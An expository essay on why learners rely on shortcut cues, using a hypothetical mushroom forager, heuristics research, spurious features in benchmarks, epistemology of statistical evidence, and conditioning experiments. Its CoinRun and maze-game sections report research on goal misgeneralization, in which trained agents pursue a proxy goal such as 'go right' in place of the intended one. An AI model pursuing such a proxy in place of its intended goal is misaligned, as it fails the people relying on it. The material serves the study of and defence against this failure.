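The lasso, which chose the 25 measurements in the gene study, uses an L1 penalty. This penalty is an inductive bias that suits problems where few features matter, but it does not remove every feature that looks relevant by chance. Fan and colleagues simulated 160 examples with 400 features, four of which mattered. They set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, as is usual, and the lasso kept 35 features. When they also required the fit to beat what chance could produce, it kept 15, including all four that mattered.

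### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people and animals often predict well because they ignore information. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things has more of something. A person who uses it ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue gives the right answer when the two things differ on it. She then compares the two things on one cue at a time, starting with the most valid, and decides by the first cue on which they differ, ignoring the rest.

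*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) uses homelessness in American cities to illustrate a rule that compares two cities on the best cue and moves to the next cue only if they tie. The best of six cues was whether a city had rent control, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. Chicago and New Orleans both lacked it, so the rule turns to the next cue, a low vacancy rate, and correctly picks Chicago. But it wrongly ranks New York above Chicago because New York had rent control.

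In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, on 20 such problems. The problems ranged from house prices to school dropout rates and had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better on average, and it used 2.4 cues per decision compared with regression's 7.7. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them, also beat regression. Gigerenzer's group had asked decision theorists to guess the result, and they expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

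Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute take-the-best's accuracy in small samples to low variance. The method ranks each cue separately and ignores correlations between cues, so it avoids the error that comes from estimating those correlations from few examples. When the researchers instead ranked each cue by its validity on the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided, which takes the correlations into account, accuracy on one of the problems fell to about the level of more complex methods.

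The advantage over regression does not always hold. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann compared methods on 63 data sets, training on half of the objects in each. Logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. After only a few training comparisons, however, tallying was generally the most accurate. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) reports that on 56 data sets, simple rules were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best of several powerful learning methods. Even on the original 20 problems, a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on one another was up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best.

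Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. They built a model that assumes the learner already knows which way each cue points and uses a penalty to pull the cue weights towards zero. With no penalty, the model behaves much like ordinary regression. As the penalty grows without limit, the weights become equal relative to one another and the model turns into tallying. A second model, which penalizes the use of correlations between cues, turns into take-the-best as its penalty grows. For both models, intermediate penalties did better than either extreme on every one of the same 20 problems. This agrees with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts an ideal reasoner.

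The forager's weights follow the same pattern, since the best compromise beats both other methods in every row of the table. Parpart and colleagues seem right that a well-chosen penalty is better than ignoring cues completely. But the forager would have to choose it, and the best fraction depends on the true difference between the slopes, which she can't estimate well from four mushrooms. Ignoring the slope puts her error only 0.2 above the best possible, while trusting the separate averages puts it 3.2 above. A simple rule can therefore be a sensible choice when data are limited, even though a better method exists.

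### The frame problem

All these methods start from a list of features that someone has already chosen. In the 20 comparisons, researchers had picked between 3 and 19 cues for each problem and left out everything else about the cities, houses and schools. A learner without such a list faces what philosophers call the frame problem, which is how to take account of the relevant facts without first examining all the irrelevant ones. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower problem, which was how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

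The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem of telling relevant from irrelevant information in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works through the consequences of pulling the wagon out, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that doing so would not change the colour of the walls. Its designers build another robot that sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but this robot is still listing irrelevant consequences to ignore when its own bomb goes off.

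The amount of checking grows much faster than the number of examples needed to rule out chance. If the forager considers every pair of her 10,000 facts, she has about 50 million candidates, 5,000 times as many as before. She needs only about 12 more mushrooms to guard against lucky matches, but she has to do 5,000 times as much checking for each mushroom. Even if she used a quick test to decide which pairs were worth considering, she would have to run it 50 million times. She must therefore ignore most facts without examining them, including some that might matter.

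## Why can a cue that is right almost every time still mislead?

If the forager ignores the spores and sorts mushrooms by cap colour alone, she gets 99 in 100 right. She may never meet an exception while she is learning, and if she does, she may take it for a mistake. Either way, her overall score will hardly suffer. The 99% figure also comes from her own forest and may not hold in another.

### When exceptions are missing or look like noise

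If 1% of mushrooms are exceptions, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a sample of 100 contains none. It takes about 300 mushrooms to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Only some of the exceptions are dangerous. If half have brown caps and purple spores and the other half have red caps and yellow spores, there is about a 61% chance that 100 mushrooms include none of the poisonous kind.

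One or two exceptions may not change her mind, since she could have smudged a spore print or mixed up two mushrooms. The minimum description length principle can be used to work out how many exceptions should. It extends the idea that shorter hypotheses are better by adding the length of a rule to the length of a description of whatever the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one with the shortest total.

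Suppose the spore rule takes 50 bits more to state than the cap rule, because it has to include instructions for making a spore print. The cap rule, though, needs a list of the mushrooms that break it. An efficient code uses log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits, for each exception and log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, for each ordinary mushroom, which averages 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081 bits per mushroom. For 100 mushrooms the list takes about 8 bits, so treating the exceptions as noise gives a much shorter description than the true rule does. The spore rule gives the shorter description only after 50/0.081, or about 620 mushrooms, by which time she will have seen about six exceptions.

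The more reliable the shortcut, the more data it takes to displace it:

| Exception rate | Chance of no exception in 100 examples | Cost of listing exceptions (bits per example) | Examples before the true rule pays for its extra 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.469 | About 110 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.081 | About 620 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.011 | About 4,400 |

Neural networks seem to follow this arithmetic fairly closely. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable cue than its shape. For each cue, they estimated a fixed penalty, based on how much error a network makes while learning to use it, and a penalty per example for the errors that remain. From these they predicted how many training examples a network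 would need before it switched from colour to shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

More data did not always help. In other experiments, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks that predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did, but only in images from the same sources as the training data. The watermarks came in many patterns, so they were hard to learn. Networks trained on a moderate number of examples relied on the shape, while those trained on many examples used the watermarks instead. A larger sample leads to the core feature only if that feature is the best predictor in the sample.

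A network can also correctly classify the exceptions in its training data without learning the core feature. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that trained networks classify the cases that match a shortcut by a shared rule and learn the exceptions one by one. Applying the same small disturbance to every input flipped the network's answers on exceptions far more often than on other cases. The forager would do something similar if she memorized the one odd mushroom by the oak tree and kept trusting brown caps.

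### What an average hides

The forager loses one percentage point of accuracy by ignoring every exception. Suppose she switches to spore prints but misreads 2% of them, whatever the cap colour. Her overall accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, so cap colour is the better method on average. But her accuracy on the exceptions rises from 0% to 98%. Spore prints are therefore better on worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a learner does worst.

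An average also treats all errors as equally bad. Schlimmer's *Mushroom Database* (1987) describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms based on a field guide to 23 species, and counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous. The rule that a mushroom is safe if it smells of almond, anise or nothing is 98.5% accurate on these records, but all 120 of its errors are poisonous mushrooms that it classifies as edible. These errors make up almost 3% of the mushrooms it classifies as edible. Adding the rule that green spores mean poison cuts the errors to 48, but removing them all takes six features, and the field guide warns that no simple rule exists.

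Averages can mislead researchers about how common shortcuts are. Models that do better on new cases from their training sources usually also do better on cases from other sources, and many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using 1,800 models that judged whether chest X-rays showed any abnormality. Accuracy on the training sources had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 images from a source the models had not seen. But for 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the training sources tended to be less accurate on these images.

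Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would give a negative correlation, so they needed to check the result on models they had not used in the search, and it held. Random selections of images still showed the strong positive correlation. The size of the problem varied between data sets. When models trained on other styles of picture had to recognize objects in sketches, the correlation was clearly negative for only about 6% of the images.

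### The fake-news corpus

The exception rate was measured where the data were collected, and it can differ elsewhere. If cap colour is unrelated to spores in the next valley, and half the mushrooms there are poisonous, the forager's rule will be right 50% of the time. If the only species in that valley are a safe red one and a poisonous brown one, the rule will always be wrong. Researchers call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

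Programs for detecting fake news routinely score above 98% on one popular collection of articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, shows that these scores are little evidence of whether the programs can detect falsehood. The collection contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple model based on word counts was 99.1% accurate. But a model given only each article's subject label was 100% accurate, because real and fake articles never shared a label. The tag "(Reuters)" also appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

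Verma found that removing the labels, the tag and duplicate articles lowered the models' F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well lowered it to 0.926. The models were relying on house style, such as "said" and the names of weekdays in the real articles and "video" and "featured image" in the fake ones.

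The models were close to useless on a different dataset, 1,267 political statements rated by PolitiFact's fact-checkers. Given one false and one true statement at random, they ranked the false one as more suspect only 54% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. All were less accurate than a program that always answers "real". The difference in length may explain part of this failure, since the statements averaged 18 words and the articles about 415.

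A test within the original collection avoids that problem. Verma trained models on articles with some subject labels and tested them on articles with others. DistilBERT, a larger model, had beaten the word-count model on the ordinary test, but its F1 fell from 0.9995 on held-back articles with the training subjects to 0.26 on the new subjects, where it flagged about three quarters of the real articles as fake. Testing on held-back examples from the same source did not reveal this failure.

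### CoinRun

When a cue fails, a learner that takes actions can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin.

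In training, the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward every time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles well. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

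Langosco and colleagues then looked at which shortcut the agent had learned. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. So the actor and the critic had learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

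When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test levels. Increasing the share of such levels helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but placed the coins at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

An agent can reach a goal by luck, which is easy to mistake for partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on levels where the coin's position was random. It got the coin in 59% of them, but a program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand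 wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their original agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that used unrewarded experience of the new levels to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. After a person chose between them, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels.

### Training against the worst shortfall

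Later work showed that a 2% share of exceptions is not always enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose reward, so distinguishing levels are exceptions.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent using the shortcut does as well as possible on ordinary levels but falls short by 1 on distinguishing ones. If a share α of the levels are distinguishing, its average shortfall is α. Real training never finds the perfect agent, only one whose average score is within some margin ε of the best, so it can produce an agent that uses the shortcut if α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the margin is 2%, an agent that fails every distinguishing level is still within the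 margin.

An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score there and the score it gets. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret. One part of the program looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that uses the shortcut has a regret of 1 on every distinguishing level, however rare such levels are, so they keep coming up until the agent stops using the shortcut. If an agent's regret is at most ε on every level, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

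Training on the lowest-scoring levels would not work as well, because some levels may be so hard that no agent can score highly on them, and these could displace the exceptions from training. Regret is low on such levels because even a better agent would not score much higher.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept pursuing the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when the share was 1%, and some worked at much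 lower shares.

The main difficulty is estimating regret, since the program usually doesn't know the best possible score. In practice, the researchers estimated that score using the highest one the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the chest game, the agent rarely did well on distinguishing levels by luck, so the estimated best score was too low and regret on those levels looked small. One of the regret-based methods then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave the same method the true best scores, it worked in all three games at every share they tried above zero. The search must also be able to reach an exception. If the training levels contain none, it can succeed only by creating some, for example by moving the cheese.

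Exceptions may also have less effect if they come late. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. In many cases, the target changed to a second object halfway through training. They compared over 100 training sequences and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents often kept pursuing features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about what was new in the second. An agent that has learned to go right might therefore keep some of that tendency after it meets exceptions, although the experiments did not test this directly.

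### When the shortcut is good enough

Relying on cap colour makes sense if errors do little harm and conditions are stable. If a spore print would prevent every error, it is worth making only when the exception rate times the harm from an error outweighs the effort of making the print. At an exception rate of 1%, the harm from an error has to be more than 100 times as great as that effort. If the forager is sorting mushrooms for a dye that needs purple spores, an error wastes only one mushroom, so she should go by the cap.

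Cap colour is not reliable enough for her to choose which mushrooms to eat. If half the mushrooms are poisonous and the exceptions are split evenly between poisonous and safe ones, 1% of brown-capped mushrooms are poisonous, and a meal of ten brown-capped ones has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one that is poisonous. She can still use cap colour to decide what to leave behind, since she loses only a few bites if she wrongly rejects a safe red mushroom.

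A shortcut can keep working while conditions stay stable. When Verma trained the fake-news models on earlier articles and tested them on later ones, their performance hardly changed, because the publishers kept the same house styles. Someone who only wanted to sort more articles from those publishers could have relied on the models for a while. The forager can check whether conditions are still stable by occasionally making a spore print, even of mushrooms she feels sure about. If the exception rate had risen to 10%, 30 prints would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one exception.

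## Is it reasonable to believe something on the strength of a cue that is almost always right?

In the forager's forest, 99% of the brown-capped mushrooms are safe. She picks one and concludes that it is safe. Whether she should eat it depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, ask whether her evidence justifies the belief itself, and they disagree about whether the 99% figure is enough.

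### Reliable processes

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, as Conee and Feldman put it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), one attraction of the theory is that we can define reliability without already using notions such as justification. We only need to count how often the process gives the right answer.

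To work out a success rate, though, we have to decide which cases are examples of the same process. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that he is looking at a computer. The process that produced his belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that very place and time. All three descriptions are correct, but the cases they cover can have different success rates. The generality problem is how to choose between the descriptions.

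How reliable the forager's method is depends on how we describe it. Judging by cap colour is right 99% of the time in this forest, but might be right only 60% of the time in forests generally. If this mushroom is an exception, she was also judging an exception by its cap, which never works. The narrowest description covers only this one judgment, and it makes her method perfectly reliable if she is right and useless if she is wrong, so a justified belief would be the same thing as a true one. Her observations fit all these descriptions equally well. Clever Hans raises the same problem, since watching the questioner was reliable only when the questioner knew the answer.

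In 2019 the philosopher Jack Lyons proposed classifying cognitive processes by their algorithms and parameters, according to a summary on PhilArchive. This might settle how to describe the forager's cognitive process. But she would use the same algorithm in every forest, so we would still have to decide which forests to count.

### Reference classes

A similar problem affects probabilities. As Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes it, we can classify a thing in various ways, and its probability can change depending on how we classify it. Suppose the forager has kept these records:

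| Class | Mushrooms checked | Share that were poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-capped | 1,000 | 1% |
| Brown-capped, beside a stream | 20 | 15% |
| Brown-capped, beside a stream, under a birch | 1 | 0% |
| The mushroom in her hand | 0 | Unknown |

All four classes contain the mushroom in her hand. The broadest ignores the stream, which may matter. The estimate for the stream is based on only three poisonous mushrooms and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The narrowest class fits the mushroom perfectly but contains no data. Choosing a class therefore involves the same trade-off between bias and variance that sometimes makes it better to ignore a cue in a small sample. *The Specific Evidence Rule* adds that a class with a single member is no longer a class in any useful sense, because it has lost the generality that made it scientific.

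Hájek argues that this problem arises for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. People often think it arises only for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency. Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide decisions.

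### The gatecrashers

Suppose the forager has found the right class and the probability really is 99%. Some philosophers think this still may not justify believing outright that the mushroom is safe. Their best-known examples come from law, where someone has to decide whether a high probability is enough.

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, so the organizers should apparently win if they sue him. They could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though they admit that 499 people have already paid. Cohen thinks the mistake is to use a kind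 of probability in which the two sides' chances must add up to one, because that rules out the possibility that both sides have a weak case.

A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium where only 10 of the 1,000 people present bought tickets. John is one of the 1,000, so the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99%. Convicting him on this basis still seems wrong, although convicting him on a video recording seems fine, even if recordings mislead just as often. Ross notes that experiments by psychologists have found the same reluctance to rely on statistics.

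The problem also arises outside court. Enoch and colleagues compare two people who believe that their lottery tickets have lost. One believes it because the chance of winning was one in a million. The other has checked the numbers in a newspaper, and because of possible misprints, there is still a one-in-a-million chance that her ticket won. Most people would say that only the second person knows that her ticket lost.

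Scholars disagree about how far real courts share this reluctance. In 1941 an oncoming bus in Massachusetts made Betty Smith swerve into a parked car, and she sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The courts rejected her claim, saying favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough. But Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that American law has no general aversion to statistical proof. The puzzle is therefore better treated as a question about what a verdict or belief should be based on.

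### A causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the statistics lack a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where six out of ten cabs are red and belong to one company. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If the company had just given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. The number of red cabs in town neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson thinks jurors who rely on the number alone can be right only by luck, whereas evidence with a causal link, if it is what it seems to be, guarantees the conclusion.

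Thomson also accepts evidence that shares a common cause with the fact it supports. If a mineral in the soil both reddens mushroom caps and promotes the poison, a red cap is the kind of evidence she wants, although the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. A feature that coincided with the poison only by chance in a forager's small basket would not be evidence of this kind.

Thomson's test gives a mixed answer about DNA matches. She doesn't discuss them, but she imagines a witness who sees a killer with four unusual features, all shared by the defendant, Mullins. If one man in ten million has all four and there are a billion men, about 100 men fit the description, and the probability that Mullins is the killer is only 1%. If nobody else has all four, only Mullins could have had the appearance that caused the witness's belief, so the evidence is individualized. By the same reasoning,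 a DNA match would pass the test if nobody else shared the profile. But we can only judge how likely that is, so the causal test relies on a probability.

### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the proportion of gatecrashers would have been almost the same, so the court would still have convicted him. If the cab had been green, a good witness would probably have said so. A belief based on DNA evidence is also generally sensitive, because if the defendant had not committed the crime, his DNA would probably not have been at the scene.

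However, Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. For their own children, they would choose a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. They distrust statistics because courts also need to give people an incentive to obey the law. If John knows that a court will convict him because 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. Few criminals can predict whether DNA found at a scene will match theirs, so DNA evidence doesn't weaken the incentive.

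The philosopher Martin Smith objects that the sensitivity test gives the wrong result in some cases. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, he imagines a truthful witness who, because of a grudge, would have blamed the same bus company whatever she had seen. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that knew nothing of the grudge could properly rely on it. He also imagines that looters carry 99 stolen televisions out of a shop and an honest customer carries out one. Joe is a looter who took his television on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing, so the evidence against him is sensitive, but convicting him on the 99% figure still seems wrong. A court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

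The forager has a related difficulty, because whether her belief is sensitive depends on how we imagine her brown-capped mushroom being poisonous. Its cap would have been red if we imagine the mushroom growing in different soil, but not if we imagine the same mushroom with only its pigment changed.

### Would an error need explaining?

Smith proposes a standard called normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given the evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If an eyewitness names the wrong bus company, there must be an explanation, such as a hallucination, a misleading logo or a lie. If 90% of the buses belong to one company and the bus responsible belongs to another, no explanation is needed. Smith thinks a verdict against a defendant requires normic support, possibly along with a high probability. He would say you may believe that Joe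 is very probably a thief, but not that he is one. Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the court's evidence.

Smith's standard has trouble with DNA, particularly with a "cold hit", where the police find a suspect only by searching a database. Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* describes a Tennessee case in which the chance that a random person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion. The appeal court upheld the conviction. But two people could share a profile by coincidence, and this would need no special explanation, so the standard would rule out convicting anyone on a cold hit alone. Di Bello argues that it would then also rule out relying on fingerprints or an eyewitness alone, since two people could have similar fingerprints or faces by coincidence.

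Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, replies that his account distinguishes these kinds of evidence, and he still opposes convictions based only on cold hits. He also mentions a weaker standard, which requires only that an error would very probably have a special explanation. A cold hit, unlike the gatecrasher statistics, could meet this standard because a false match is much more likely to come from a laboratory mistake or a frame-up than from coincidence.

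Smith rightly warns against treating the chance of a random match as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Suppose 10 million people besides the defendant could have committed a crime, and one person in a million has the profile. About ten of the others would match, so with no other evidence the probability that the defendant left the sample is about 1 in 11. If one person in 5 billion has the profile, the expected number of other matches is 0.002 and the probability rises to about 99.8%, assuming nobody made a mistake or planted the sample.

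### The case for probability

Legal probabilists hold that a verdict needs only a high enough probability. One of their explanations for the contrary intuition is that statistics make the risk of error easier to see. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro observes that a figure such as 4% makes the risk explicit, while the risk that an eyewitness is wrong is hard to calculate. He doubts that this difference matters much morally. The philosopher David Papineau goes further in *The disvalue of knowledge* (2019), arguing that the concept of knowledge is a relic and that concern with it distorts how courts use statistics.

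Probabilists can also argue from the number of errors. A court that finds against all 1,000 spectators at Cohen's rodeo makes 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if it finds for them all. At the stadium, convicting everyone would punish 10 innocent people, while acquitting everyone would free 990 guilty ones. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should still prefer to convict, unless the effect on incentives changes the total.

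Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just Probabilities*, combines the two approaches. He keeps probability thresholds but argues, drawing on Thomson, that working out the relevant probability takes causal reasoning as well as statistics. This seems the most useful view for a learner. If the forager knew that 1% was the right figure for the mushroom in her hand, it's hard to see what else she would need to decide what to do with it. But she seldom knows that, and understanding why cap colour goes with spore colour would help her judge whether the figure applies.

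### Total evidence and Good's theorem

The requirement that a reasoner use everything she knows, called the requirement of total evidence, partly answers the question of which facts a probability should reflect. If the forager knows that the mushroom grew beside a stream, she can't simply quote the 1% figure for brown caps in general. But the requirement doesn't settle whether she should look for more evidence.

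In 1967 I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, and adds that Frank Ramsey had too, in an unpublished note.

Suppose that eating a safe mushroom is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth −50 and leaving a mushroom is worth 0. If a mushroom has a 1% chance of being poisonous, eating it has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50, or 0.49. If the forager could get an infallible spore print for free, she would eat the mushroom 99% of the time and leave it otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.99.

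The general proof compares two quantities. Let P(s) be the probability of a state s, such as "poisonous", and U(a, s) the utility of an act a in that state. A reasoner who acts at once can expect

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

One who first learns which of several results e is true can choose the best act for each result, so she can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

If she chose the same act whatever the result, the second quantity would equal the first, because the probabilities after each result average out to the original ones. Being free to choose a different act for some results can raise the second quantity but cannot lower it.

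The proof assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort. According to what Wheeler calls Bayesian lore, every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden expense of this kind. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the outcomes, so it wouldn't cover a spore print that ruined the mushroom. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem is false without such assumptions. Finally, Good assumes that the reasoner learns each result for certain and revises her probabilities by the standard rule, called conditionalization. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence.

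Even when all of this holds, the theorem is about what the reasoner expects given her own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the forager moves to a valley where half the mushrooms are poisonous and half have brown caps, but cap colour has nothing to do with poison. If she couldn't see the caps, she would leave every mushroom and score 0. When she sees a brown cap, she assumes the risk is 1% and eats the mushroom. She expects to score 0.49 on average, but the real average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50, or −24.5, so seeing the caps makes her much worse off.

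Extra information can also do harm when the learner has every individual frequency right. Suppose that half the mushrooms in another forest are also poisonous, and that a smooth stem and a white ring each indicate a safe mushroom with 90% reliability. With these utilities, she should eat a mushroom only if the risk is below 1 in 51, or about 2%, so a smooth stem alone is not enough. If she then notices a white ring and treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and gets 81 to 1, a risk of about 1.2%, so she eats the mushroom. But if smooth stems and white rings always occur together, the ring adds no information. The risk is still 10%, and her average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1.

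She could protect herself by allowing for the possibility that her model is wrong. Suppose she had thought, in the valley where cap colour is irrelevant, that there was a 10% chance her rule didn't apply. She would then have put the risk from a brown cap at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, and left the mushroom alone. She would have done the same with any doubt above about 2%.

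## How do people and other animals decide which cues matter?

The forager can calculate probabilities on paper, but most learners have to divide credit among cues without explicit calculation. Psychologists use conditioning experiments to study how they do this. In these experiments, an animal encounters a cue followed by something that matters to it, such as food or a shock. Psychologists measure how much it has learned by how strongly it later responds to the cue. Early theorists assumed that a cue gains strength whenever it occurs with the outcome. If so, every cue that reliably accompanied a shock would become equally frightening.

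### Blocking

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that pairing a cue with an outcome is not always enough for an animal to learn that one predicts the other. He first trained one group of rats to expect a shock after a noise. He then gave these rats and an untrained group the noise and a light together, followed by a shock, and finally tested the light alone. To measure fear, he divided the number of times a rat pressed a lever for food during the light by its total presses during the light and an equal period just before it. A score of 0 means the rat stopped pressing, and 0.5 means the light made no difference. The untrained group scored about 0.05 and the pretrained group about 0.45, although the shock had followed the light equally often for both.

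Kamin called this effect blocking and concluded that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. The trained rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so they learned little about the light. Clever Hans may have ignored the numbers on Pfungst's cards for the same reason, since he could already tell from the questioner's head movements when to stop.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

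In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed Kamin's idea as a formula. Each cue has a strength V, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

As *How common is a common error term?* explains, λ is the amount of learning the outcome can support, ΣV is the total strength of the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. Earlier theorists had calculated a separate error for each cue. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Rescorla and Wagner's critical change was to calculate a single error from all the cues together.

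Suppose λ is 1 when the shock occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and αβ is 0.2 for every cue. If a light alone comes before the shock, the light's strength rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial and by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 on the second. The table compares this light with one that appears together with a noise.

| Pairings with shock | Light alone | Light with a new noise | Light with a noise already at strength 1 |
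|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0 |
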